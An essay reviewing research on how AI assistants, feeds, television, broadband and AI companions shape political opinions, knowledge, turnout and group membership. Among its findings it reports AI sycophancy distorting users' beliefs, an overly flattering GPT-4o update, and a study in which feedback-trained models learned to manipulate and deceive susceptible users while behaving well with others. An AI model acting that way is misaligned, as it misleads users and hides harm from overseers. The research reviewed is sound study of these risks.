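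In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant set up to argue for one answer changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers who receive suggestions spend less effort on recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the AI's. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent time thinking about its argument.

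The researchers built the slant into these assistants, so the experiments don't show how slanted everyday assistants are. But a writer couldn't tell a deliberate slant from one that came from the training data, and there is no obvious reason the accidental kind would affect her less.

People defer to AI on matters much less contentious than politics. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Working with a biased AI system also made their judgments more biased.

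### X's feed

A feed can influence its users for much longer than a single answer or writing task. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment with 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds X offered and paid them to stay on it. One feed showed posts from accounts the user followed in chronological order, and the other used an algorithm to reorder those posts and add others.

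About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. Switching it on moved opinions about policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20 to 25 percent. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

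Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. They would keep seeing the activists' posts after switching back to the chronological feed. This may also be why the Meta experiments around the 2020 election, which took ranked feeds away from people who had already used them, found no change in attitudes. However, the people who had chosen X's chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

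If the explanation is right, a government that discovered the problem after ten years could not undo the drift in people's preferences by abolishing the feed or restoring the old one.

The experiment can't show whether anyone at X intended the conservative slant. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one, so the slant could be a by-product of selecting for engagement. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content under its previous owners, which fits this explanation. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on what a platform's owner prefers.

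An effect of 0.12 SD is small, but more than three times the estimate for Kalla's chatbot, which secretly tried to persuade its users for eight weeks. The two uncertainty ranges overlap. One plausible reason for the difference is that the feed showed people political content every time they opened it, while the chatbot discussed politics only when its users brought it up.

The change in what people saw may matter more to whether they notice a loss of influence than the shift in their opinions. News organizations supplied 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the algorithmic one, while entertainment accounts supplied 42 percent and 52 percent. Activists' share was also higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27 percent compared with 22, so the algorithm did not hide politics. But activists usually publicize the losses that suit their cause, and someone who relied on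 them might never hear of the others.

### Everyday conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* studies what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Its researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant would distort her beliefs if it led her to think the forest was degraded scrubland. It would distort her value judgment if it pressured her into putting the economy first against her own values. It would distort her action if the public comment she asked it to write did not express her position.

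Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least a moderate risk of one of the three distortions appeared in about 5 percent of conversations about society and culture, about 8 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 percent of those about software development. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. In some conversations it agreed with users who claimed that government agencies were persecuting them.

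All these figures measure potential harm. A transcript can show that someone asked Claude to settle a moral question, but not what she would have decided alone or whether she acted on the answer. The researchers counted a distortion as realized only if the same conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting that she had sent a message Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgments.

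The true rates of realized distortion are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. The classification is also rough. More than 95 percent of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a scale of only four levels, an error of one level could turn a mild case into a moderate one.

The researchers also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion rose during that year, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10 percent. The release of two new Claude models shortly before June probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the increase took several months.

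Changes in what people talked about can explain only part of the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations. Better models could also have raised the rate by reducing complaints about errors. Suppose 500 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about basic errors and 20 of the others carry a risk of distortion, a rate of 2 percent. If better models cut the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 20 conversations make up 3.3 percent of the remaining 600.

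### Training on approval

For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with at least a moderate risk of it than to conversations in general. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, often using a *preference model* that predicts which answers people will like. Such training could therefore reward distortion as well as flattery.

User ratings are also a poor way to detect harm. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still got above-average approval. Approval was much lower when users had acted against their own values, and these users had often said they regretted what they did. Approval therefore fell mainly where people recognized the harm. Users who don't notice that their beliefs have changed have no reason to give a thumbs down.

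Actual training may not follow raw approval this closely. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to invite distorting answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt. Selecting the answers that the preference model rated highest did not substantially change the share that were distorting. Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset people's liking for agreement.

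*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

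Sycophancy has no fixed political direction, because the same model could encourage an angry citizen and reassure a contented one. It may still make organizing harder. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. A tenants' group, for example, is unlikely to last if its members quarrel and each has a chatbot telling her she was right.

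In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Using other AI models to filter out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, but a company that checked only a few hundred ordinary conversations could easily miss such targeted manipulation.

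### Interest in politics and readiness to object

None of these studies measured whether AI made people less interested in politics or less ready to object to a loss of influence. Shu and colleagues came closest by asking about strikes, but a person can approve of strikes and still be unwilling to join one. Gauthier and colleagues found that some users followed more political activists, but their results don't cover voting, protest or interest in politics. The research on Claude looked at conversations one at a time, so it could not show whether anyone gradually stopped caring about an issue.

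Nor can the measured shifts in opinion stand in for readiness to object, as the petition experiments showed.

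## Entertainment, political knowledge and turnout

Experiments on AI measure what people think minutes or weeks after using it. Researchers have been able to study television and broadband over much longer periods. Both reached some places years before others, so researchers could compare political knowledge and turnout between those places. Much of what people watched had no political message, but it gave them something more enjoyable to do than follow the news.

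### News by default

In the 1960s and 1970s, many Americans with little interest in politics watched the evening news. *News vs. Entertainment* (Prior, 2005) explains that people first decided to watch television and then picked whichever program they disliked least. The networks all showed news around dinner time, so people who had turned on the set for entertainment also saw the news and learned something about politics from it.

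Cable television and the internet made both entertainment and news available at any hour. Prior argues that people who like news then learn more and vote more, while people who prefer entertainment do less of both. This can happen without any change in people's preferences. The three network newscasts once had almost 90 percent of the audience because little else was on. Many Americans may never have had much interest in politics, so the newscasts' later decline doesn't prove that they lost it.

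To test this, Prior had 2,358 randomly selected Americans rank television genres in early 2002, and interviewed 1,650 of them again in April 2003. He estimated how access to cable and home internet affected their answers to 15 political questions in 2003, allowing for what they had known a year earlier. His estimates imply these effects of having both rather than neither:

| Where the person ranks news among ten genres | Share of people | Change in correct answers (out of 15) |
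|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | +1.1 |
| Second | 11% | +0.6 |
| Third | 14% | +0.2 |
| Fourth | 17% | −0.3 |
| Unranked | 50% | −0.7 |
| Disliked | 3% | −1.2 |

The average change is a loss of about 0.3 answers, which is small compared with the gap between the groups. Among people with both media, those who liked news best knew about 27 percent more than those who disliked it. The gap between the most and least educated was about 9 percent. Among people with neither, preference for news made almost no difference to knowledge.

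Turnout also diverged, though Prior had to rely on people's own reports of whether they voted in 2002. Having both media lowered the probability of voting from about 69 to 64 percent among people who left news unranked or disliked it, and raised it from about 65 to 82 percent among those who ranked it in their top three. If nothing changed for the people in between, overall turnout rose by more than two points. In Granovetter's model, this would mean more people ready to start a protest but fewer ready to join once others had started.

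People choose whether to buy cable, so subscribers may have differed from non-subscribers in ways Prior could not measure. He found a similar pattern for cable in national surveys from 1996 and 2000, but internet access did not widen the knowledge gap in those surveys. A gap is also an incomplete measure of harm. *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* points out that gaps can persist even if everyone learns from the news. If citizens are to notice a loss of influence, the number who know about it matters more than how far the less informed lag behind enthusiasts.

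### What American television replaced

Broadcast television compares favorably with the cable and internet that followed it in Prior's analysis, but it compares less favorably with the newspapers and radio that preceded it. Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) found that the arrival of television reduced turnout in congressional elections.

Some American cities got television more than ten years before others, partly by accident. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, then stopped issuing licenses from 1948 to 1952 while it worked out how to prevent interference between stations. Broadcasts reached small rural counties that happened to be near a large city. Gentzkow could therefore compare these counties with similar ones that got television later.

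Across 3,081 counties, each year of television lowered turnout in off-year elections (those without a presidential race) by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly two points per decade. The estimate for presidential years was 0.07 points a year, indistinguishable from zero. Gentzkow calculates that television explains about half of the decline in off-year turnout since the 1950s.

Newspaper and radio use fell sharply when television arrived. In 1952, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Television covered national politics but had very little coverage of local races. Its effect on off-year turnout was larger where a station's area included more congressional districts, which left less airtime for each race.

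A new medium does not always reduce turnout. Gentzkow cites research that found radio raised turnout in 1930s elections for governor, and other research suggesting that Fox News, a conservative cable channel, did so more recently. Both carried a lot of politics. The effect seems to depend on how much political news a medium supplies and how much political news from other sources people give up for it.

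### Berlusconi's channels

American television carried both news and entertainment, so Gentzkow could not isolate the effect of entertainment. That effect is easier to isolate in Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, spread across the country in the 1980s. About 90 percent of its airtime was light entertainment and films, and it had no newscasts until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave 34 percent of its airtime to news and 22 percent to educational programs.

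Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used the locations of all 1,710 transmitters Mediaset operated in 1985 to calculate how strong the signal was in each municipality and how strong it would have been without hills in the way. They then compared nearby municipalities whose reception differed because of the terrain. About half of Italians could get a good signal in 1985, and almost everyone had Mediaset by the end of 1990, so the study measures the effect of a few extra years of access.

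A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the vote share of Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by about 0.85 percentage points in 1994, when he first ran for office. The effect lasted through the 2008 election. In 2013 it disappeared, but the same places gave about half a percentage point more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a very different ideology.

Surveys of individuals show whom the channels affected. The table gives the effect of the same difference in signal, by age in 1985. The numeracy survey did not include the two oldest groups.

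| Age in 1985 | Numeracy score (average about 253) | Interested in politics (percentage points) | Gets news mainly from Mediaset (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | −16.8 | −14.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 to 24 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 25 to 44 | −2.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 45 to 54 | | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| 55 or older | | −3.3 | 17.0 |

Only three of these effects are statistically distinguishable from zero: the two large losses among people who were children in 1985 and the 17-point increase among the oldest. The children grew up less interested in politics, scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy, and were less likely to join voluntary associations. The older viewers kept their interest in politics but grew attached to the network and later watched its newscasts, which favored Berlusconi.

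The numeracy result comes from a survey of only 4,598 people and may overstate the damage. Durante and colleagues also had test scores for 1.36 million military conscripts who were about 7 to 12 years old in 1985. A stronger signal lowered their average score by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, although it raised the share with very low scores by 8 to 25 percent.

The estimated effect of Mediaset's television channels on turnout was slightly positive in all six elections from 1994 to 2013, though usually too small to distinguish from zero. Italians with a stronger early Mediaset signal were also about six percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote. Even so, the first politician to benefit was the channels' owner.

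Berlusconi said he had no plan to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. If so, the loss of interest in politics was a side effect of a commercial product, and the product's owner could still exploit that loss ten years later.

### Western television in East Germany

Entertainment seems to have made some people more content with a dictatorship. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses*, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) used this difference and formerly secret East German surveys to estimate the effect of Western television on its viewers. Those who could watch it were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country fit this result.

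Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched Western channels mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable. The channels also carried news from a country that wanted the regime gone, but most viewers, like the Beijing students with free access to foreign websites, used their access mainly for other things. Unlike China's paid posters, who try to distract people, nobody in West Germany was trying to pacify East Germans.

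The regime fell despite this contentment. In a later study of the 1989 revolution, Kern compared similar counties with and without Western television and found no evidence that it affected how quickly or how far protest spread. An effect on satisfaction in quiet years may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do once a movement has started. Greater satisfaction could still delay the start of a movement, but that is much harder to measure.

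### Broadband and the vote

Broadband gives people more news and more entertainment, and studies of its effects disagree. Early German broadband ran over old telephone lines, and technical quirks of that network left some places without it for reasons unrelated to politics. Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, used these quirks and found that internet availability reduced turnout. They link this to people watching less television and consuming more entertainment online. In an earlier version of the paper, they call the effects small.

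Czernich (2011), in *Broadband Internet and Political Participation*, also studied Germany, using municipalities' distance from the telephone network's connection points, but found that broadband raised turnout. The two studies use similar natural experiments and disagree on the direction of the effect, so they are a poor basis for predicting what AI will do.

The British evidence is more worrying. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019), in *Internet and Politics*, found that the internet displaced radio and newspapers and lowered turnout in local elections, especially among younger and less educated people. Naked Capitalism's *Does Better Internet Access Wind Up Disenfranchising Lower Income Groups?* (2016), which republishes the economists' summary, reports no such effect in elections before broadband arrived. This makes it less likely that turnout was already falling in the places that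 got broadband early.

Gavazza and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that councils in areas with more broadband taxed and spent less, particularly on services for less educated voters. If that is right, people who stopped voting also lost some of the spending their votes had secured. Disengagement would then reduce people's influence as well as make them less likely to correct the loss.

Some effects may reverse. The same summary cites work by Filipe Campante and co-authors on Italy, where broadband at first lowered turnout in national elections but over time encouraged other kinds of participation, online and offline. They also linked broadband to support for the Five Star Movement. People whom a medium draws away from established parties may later be open to a movement that recruits through it.

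### Full polling stations and accidental news

Abundant entertainment does not seem to have caused a steady decline in voting. About two thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest share in more than a century, and turnout in 2024 was only slightly lower. Germany's 2025 election had a turnout of 82.5 percent, the highest since reunification. In Britain, however, turnout fell to about 60 percent in 2024, its lowest since 2001.

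These figures show that more entertainment doesn't always mean fewer voters. Entertainment may still have lowered turnout by less than fierce or close contests raised it, since nobody knows how many people would have voted without streaming and smartphones. National elections are also a weak test, because Gentzkow found the clearest losses in off-year races and Gavazza and colleagues found theirs in local ones, where a voter who doesn't seek out information may never hear of the candidates.

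People also still come across news by accident. In a 2018 study of four countries, Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that people who used social media for other purposes saw more online news sources than people who did not use it. The difference was larger for those with little interest in news. The survey could not show that social media caused the difference, but removing reshared posts in the Meta experiment did reduce what users knew about the news.

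How much news people come across this way depends on how a company ranks its feed. X's algorithm, for example, showed users much less from news organizations than the chronological feed did. A company can also show each user a different feed, whereas neighbors watching the same channel in 1970 saw the same program. As a result, the people who most need to come across news by accident may be the least likely to do so.

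Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen write in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* that it is disputed whether more choice widens these gaps. Effects found for one medium in one decade don't necessarily hold for others. Mediaset took over evening viewing in a country with few channels, and American television drew readers away from newspapers that most households bought. A new source of entertainment today will mostly compete with other entertainment, and a person who moves from one video app to another loses no political news.

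### Unlimited and personalized entertainment

Prior's mechanism suggests who might still lose some. Suppose a viewer compares the news with *n* other programs and watches the news only if she likes none of them better. If each program independently has a chance *b* of beating the news, she watches the news with probability

*(1 − b)ⁿ*

The table applies this to two invented viewers. The first is bored by politics and, for each program, has a 30 percent chance of preferring it to the news. The second likes politics and has a 1 percent chance.

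| Other programs available | Bored viewer watches the news | Interested viewer watches the news |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 98% |
| 10 | 3% | 90% |
| 50 | Almost never | 61% |
| 500 | Almost never | Under 1% |

The bored viewer stopped watching the news as soon as she got cable, so AI can hardly reduce her news viewing further. The interested viewer still chooses the news 61 percent of the time when she has 50 alternatives, if each has a 1 percent chance of appealing to her more. An unlimited supply of programs or a better fit to her tastes could change that. If personalization raised each program's chance to 5 percent, she would choose the news 8 percent of the time with the same 50 alternatives.

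The calculation overstates the effect, because a tenth cooking video is unlikely to attract someone who has rejected nine, and many people follow the news from habit or duty. AI could also make the news more appealing, for example by turning a council's minutes into a short film about the viewer's street. Still, the calculation shows why the next decline in political knowledge and turnout could occur among the people Prior found had gained from more choice. A movement would also need these people most at the start.

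Companies have begun to supply such entertainment. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, both with feeds of AI-generated videos. OpenAI said Sora passed a million downloads in under five days. Later that year Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new YouTube account and classified 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown as AI-generated.

Downloads and video counts measure curiosity and supply, but they don't show what people stopped doing to watch. Neither the two companies nor Kapwing measured whether viewers knew less about politics or voted less. The Italian results suggest that a study of adults over a few months could miss the main effect, because the people whose interest in politics suffered were under ten when the channels arrived, and the difference appeared in surveys taken when they were adults.

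### Avoiding the news and asking a chatbot

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey covering dozens of countries, 40 percent of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. Common reasons were that it hurt their mood or wore them out. Better entertainment may make avoidance easier, but these people avoid the news as much because it is unpleasant as because they prefer something else. Someone who avoids it because it makes her feel powerless may already have noticed a loss of influence and given up on correcting it.

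The same report found that 7 percent of people, and 15 percent of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. Chatbots have gained many users since then, so the shares are probably higher now. More people see AI answers through search engines. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15 percent when none did. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. Google shows summaries for questions that a sentence or two can answer, which may explain some of the gap in clicks on ordinary results.

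Luettgau and colleagues found that a chatbot can inform people as well as a search engine can on the questions they ask. But someone who opens a newspaper's site to check a bus timetable may also see that the council plans to close a library, while a chatbot would give her only the timetable. Neither Pew nor the Reuters Institute measured how much political knowledge people lose this way.

AI answers could also affect people who never use them. Newspapers earn money from visits to their websites, and a local paper that loses enough visits to AI answers may cut its reporting or close. Gentzkow's results suggest that turnout would fall first in local elections. A chatbot could replace the lost coverage of council meetings only if the council published a full record and someone thought to ask about it.

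## AI companions and the groups that organizing depends on

A resident who opposes the council's plan to close the library still needs other people to act with. Organizers usually find those people through *associational life*, meaning membership in clubs, unions, congregations and other groups where people meet, learn civic skills and recruit one another. If AI companions replaced some of those people, or took up the evenings when groups meet, citizens could become harder to organize even if what they know and want stayed the same.

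### Who gets asked

Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, argue that people do not take part in politics because they can't, because they don't want to, or because nobody has invited them. Taking part requires money, free time and *civic skills*, such as running a meeting or writing a persuasive letter. Adults pick up these skills at work, in organizations and in churches and synagogues, often while doing something unrelated to politics.

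In The American Prospect, the same three political scientists give the example of a parent who organizes a school book fair. She practices skills she could use in a campaign and joins a network whose members may ask her to take part in politics. But these benefits go mostly to people who are already advantaged. In both 1967 and 1990, Americans with the highest incomes were three times as likely as those with the lowest to be active members of organizations. In 1990, 24 percent of people who received Social Security belonged to an organization concerned with that benefit, compared with 2 percent of people on welfare. Churches develop civic skills more equally, and American blue-collar workers were more likely to practice them in church than in a union.

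Recruiters add to the inequality because they look for people who are likely to agree and be useful. According to a brief the three scholars wrote for the Scholars Strategy Network, the top fifth of Americans by income gave 60 percent of the political donations made on request but only a third of unprompted ones.

The best-known study of recruitment is about Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that sent volunteers, mostly white northern students, to register Black voters in Mississippi. Segregationists murdered three campaign workers as it began. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared 720 applicants who went with 241 who withdrew. In a passage from his 1988 book that Milan quotes in *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam concluded that those who went were not appreciably more committed than the others but had closer ties to the project. They belonged to more organizations, had done more civil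 rights work and knew more of the other volunteers. Those who were still politically active in the 1980s had also kept more ties to organizations and other activists.

McAdam could not assign friendships at random, and the keenest applicants may have sought out activist friends. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006) tested his account on a risky campaign by Nicaragua Exchange, part of the 1980s peace movement. It confirmed that personal ties matter but questioned whether organizational ties play a separate role. If they don't, an AI companion would harm recruitment more by replacing a friend than by replacing a club meeting.

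Organizations also differ in what they do with recruits. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared more and less active local chapters of two American associations. The most active chapters asked many people for small contributions, but they also gave members responsibility and coached them until some could recruit and lead others. The petition experiments showed that a chatbot can get people to make small contributions. It could probably also coach a new organizer, but the organizer would still need members to organize.

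### What five lost contacts would cost

Suppose each person a citizen knows has a 5 percent chance of asking her to join a campaign this year, independently of the others. If she knows *n* people, the chance that at least one asks is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

| Contacts | Chance of at least one request |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 0 | 0% |

Dropping from 20 contacts to 15 reduces a person's chance of being asked to take part by about a sixth, while dropping from 10 to 5 reduces it by more than two fifths. Losing a few contacts therefore matters most for people who already have few.

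The people who might have asked her to join the campaign lose contacts too, so some of them never join it themselves and have no reason to recruit her. If this lowered each contact's chance of asking her from 5 to 4 percent, her chance of being asked by at least one of 15 contacts would fall from 54 to 46 percent.

Real contacts do not act independently. Twenty members of one choir may all ask her on the same evening or never ask, so the number of separate groups she belongs to may matter more than the number of people she knows. As in Granovetter's model, her friends also affect whether she says yes.

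### What television and broadband displaced

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam documented a decline in American civic engagement and trust that had begun in the 1960s. He attributed perhaps a quarter of it to television and other electronic entertainment. Schlozman and her colleagues complained that the debate about this decline ignored who was taking part, and mentioned the possibility that youth soccer leagues were simply replacing bowling leagues. Putnam also had little evidence that television was a cause. He acknowledged this, and relied on a single study of three isolated Canadian communities, as Olken (2009) points out in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*

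Olken's own study is much stronger. He surveyed more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block television signals in some places but not in others nearby. Each additional channel available led villagers to spend about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. It also meant about 7 percent fewer groups in the village, or about 12 fewer than the average of 179, which included savings clubs, school committees and religious study groups. Adults took part in about 4 percent fewer types of activity and reported less trust in others. Total social activity fell, so they had not moved from formal groups to informal gatherings.

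A second comparison covered all of rural Indonesia before and after private television arrived in the 1990s. Each new channel lowered a person's chance of having taken part in any social organization in the previous three months by 2.4 percentage points.

However, Olken found little sign that villages with better television reception governed themselves worse. Each village was building a road, and the builders had to account for the money at public meetings. Fewer people attended where reception was better, but just as many spoke, those present were just as likely to discuss corruption or take serious action over it, and no more money went missing. The villagers who stayed home because of television may have been those who would have sat silently. This is reassuring about routine oversight, but less so about resistance to a loss of influence, because the road program had already arranged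 the meetings, while citizens who want to reverse a decision usually have to call the meeting themselves.

*Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) followed British households from 1997 to 2017. Early broadband ran over copper telephone wires and was slower the farther a home was from the local exchange. Exchange locations dated from the 1930s, when distance made no difference to call quality. Distance had no connection with changes in civic life until fast internet arrived. After that, living 1.8 kilometers closer to the exchange made people 4.7 percent less likely to take part in civic organizations. The fall was 7.8 percent for volunteering and similar associations and 5.1 percent for organizations such as political parties.

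Broadband did not measurably harm friendships, but it seems to have displaced the time-consuming groups in which people meet strangers. AI companions might affect close relationships more than broadband did, because they imitate friendship.

Displacement is not inevitable. Geraci and colleagues cite a study of East Germany that found no significant effect of internet use on social capital. They suggest that Germans used the internet more for community affairs and keeping in touch, while Britons used it more for shopping and entertainment. They also cite evidence that VK, a Russian social network, helped the protests of 2011. Unlike VK, an AI companion normally doesn't connect its users to one another, so a thousand people could complain to it about the same decree without learning that they agree.

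### How common AI companionship is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33 percent of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Most of the people who had done so at all used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, so counting only companion app users would miss much of this behavior. Younger adults were more likely to have used AI this way.

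Teenagers seem to use AI companions more. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and reported that 72 percent had tried one and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. But many users were motivated by curiosity or entertainment, and 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, while only 6 percent spent less.

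### Loneliness, attachment and time with other people

AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. Participants who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session.

AI companions could make organizing easier or harder. Loneliness is one reason people join a choir or accept a neighbor's invitation, and a companion that relieves it every evening might remove that reason. But people who have been lonely for a long time often withdraw from others, so relief could give them the confidence to go out. The trials that followed people for several weeks have not shown which effect is larger.

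OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the largest trial of ChatGPT's social effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start.

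But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led some of them to use the chatbot heavily. Loneliness and socializing fell slightly over the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Participants randomly assigned to voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text who spent the same time chatting, and those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own.

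Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, randomized the chatbot's personality instead. They adjusted the internal signals of a Llama model to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and shared more about itself over time, while the least was cold and formal. Each of the 2,028 participants talked with one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

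Participants rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging at the twentieth session. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of the cold ones, and at the end of the month they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 users. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, a little above that of the typical model released in 2025.

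None of this measurably changed people's social health, a score that combined loneliness with contact with friends and family. People who used the warm versions scored 0.04 SD better than those who used the cold ones (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). A few minutes a day with a friendlier chatbot therefore did not cut people off from others within a month. But the cold versions were also AI, so the comparison cannot show what people gave up to use either kind. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

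*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games without AI. Replika had no significant effect overall on their social health or relationships. The trial had only 183 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Olken's estimates give a rough idea of how small the effect might be. For each extra minute a day of television and radio, villagers took part in 0.3 percent fewer types of activity. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day. At the same rate, that would reduce participation by 1.6 percent, probably too little for the trial to detect, while half an hour a day would reduce it by 9 percent. Talking to a chatbot may displace more socializing than watching television does, because it meets some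 of the same needs. It may displace less if the user would otherwise have been watching television.

### Membership, protest and voting

No one appears to have published a study of whether using an AI companion makes people more or less likely to join a group, protest or vote. In the trials, researchers asked participants about loneliness, friends and family. In Britain, broadband reduced membership in groups without harming friendships, so a trial that measured only friendships could miss a decline in group membership, which is the loss that matters most to organizers.

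*Digital Companionship* (2025) comes closest to the subject. It surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika, and asked what they thought of AI taking part in politics. One 23-year-old man suggested that AI might be better than people at choosing candidates, while others worried about bias in the software or its developers. Many thought that citizenship and government should remain human. These opinions don't show whether the participants went to meetings.

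Researchers also have trouble observing companion users over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that there are relatively few studies of people who use the popular apps because access to the apps' data is limited. Only the companies could see whether someone who talks to a companion every evening skips that conversation on the night her union meets.

### People with few ties, and clubs with bad aims

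The people most drawn to AI companions may have few friends or groups to lose. In the earlier example, someone with no contacts has no chance of being asked to take part, so a companion cannot lower that chance. It might even raise it, if she practices difficult conversations with the companion and then has them with people. In the Common Sense Media survey, about four in ten teenage users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practiced with AI.

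Chatbots can also encourage people to spend time with others. An AI classifier labeled about 15 percent of ChatGPT's text messages in the OpenAI trial as suggesting a social activity with other people. A companion could also suggest a tenants' meeting, though a company that earns money from time spent in its app has little reason to build that feature.

However, one result of the ChatGPT trial goes against the hope that companions help isolated people. Among participants who had socialized little at the start, those assigned personal conversations socialized less at the end. The effect was small and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. It could matter because a person who goes from five contacts to three is much less likely to hear from a recruiter than one who goes from 20 to 18.

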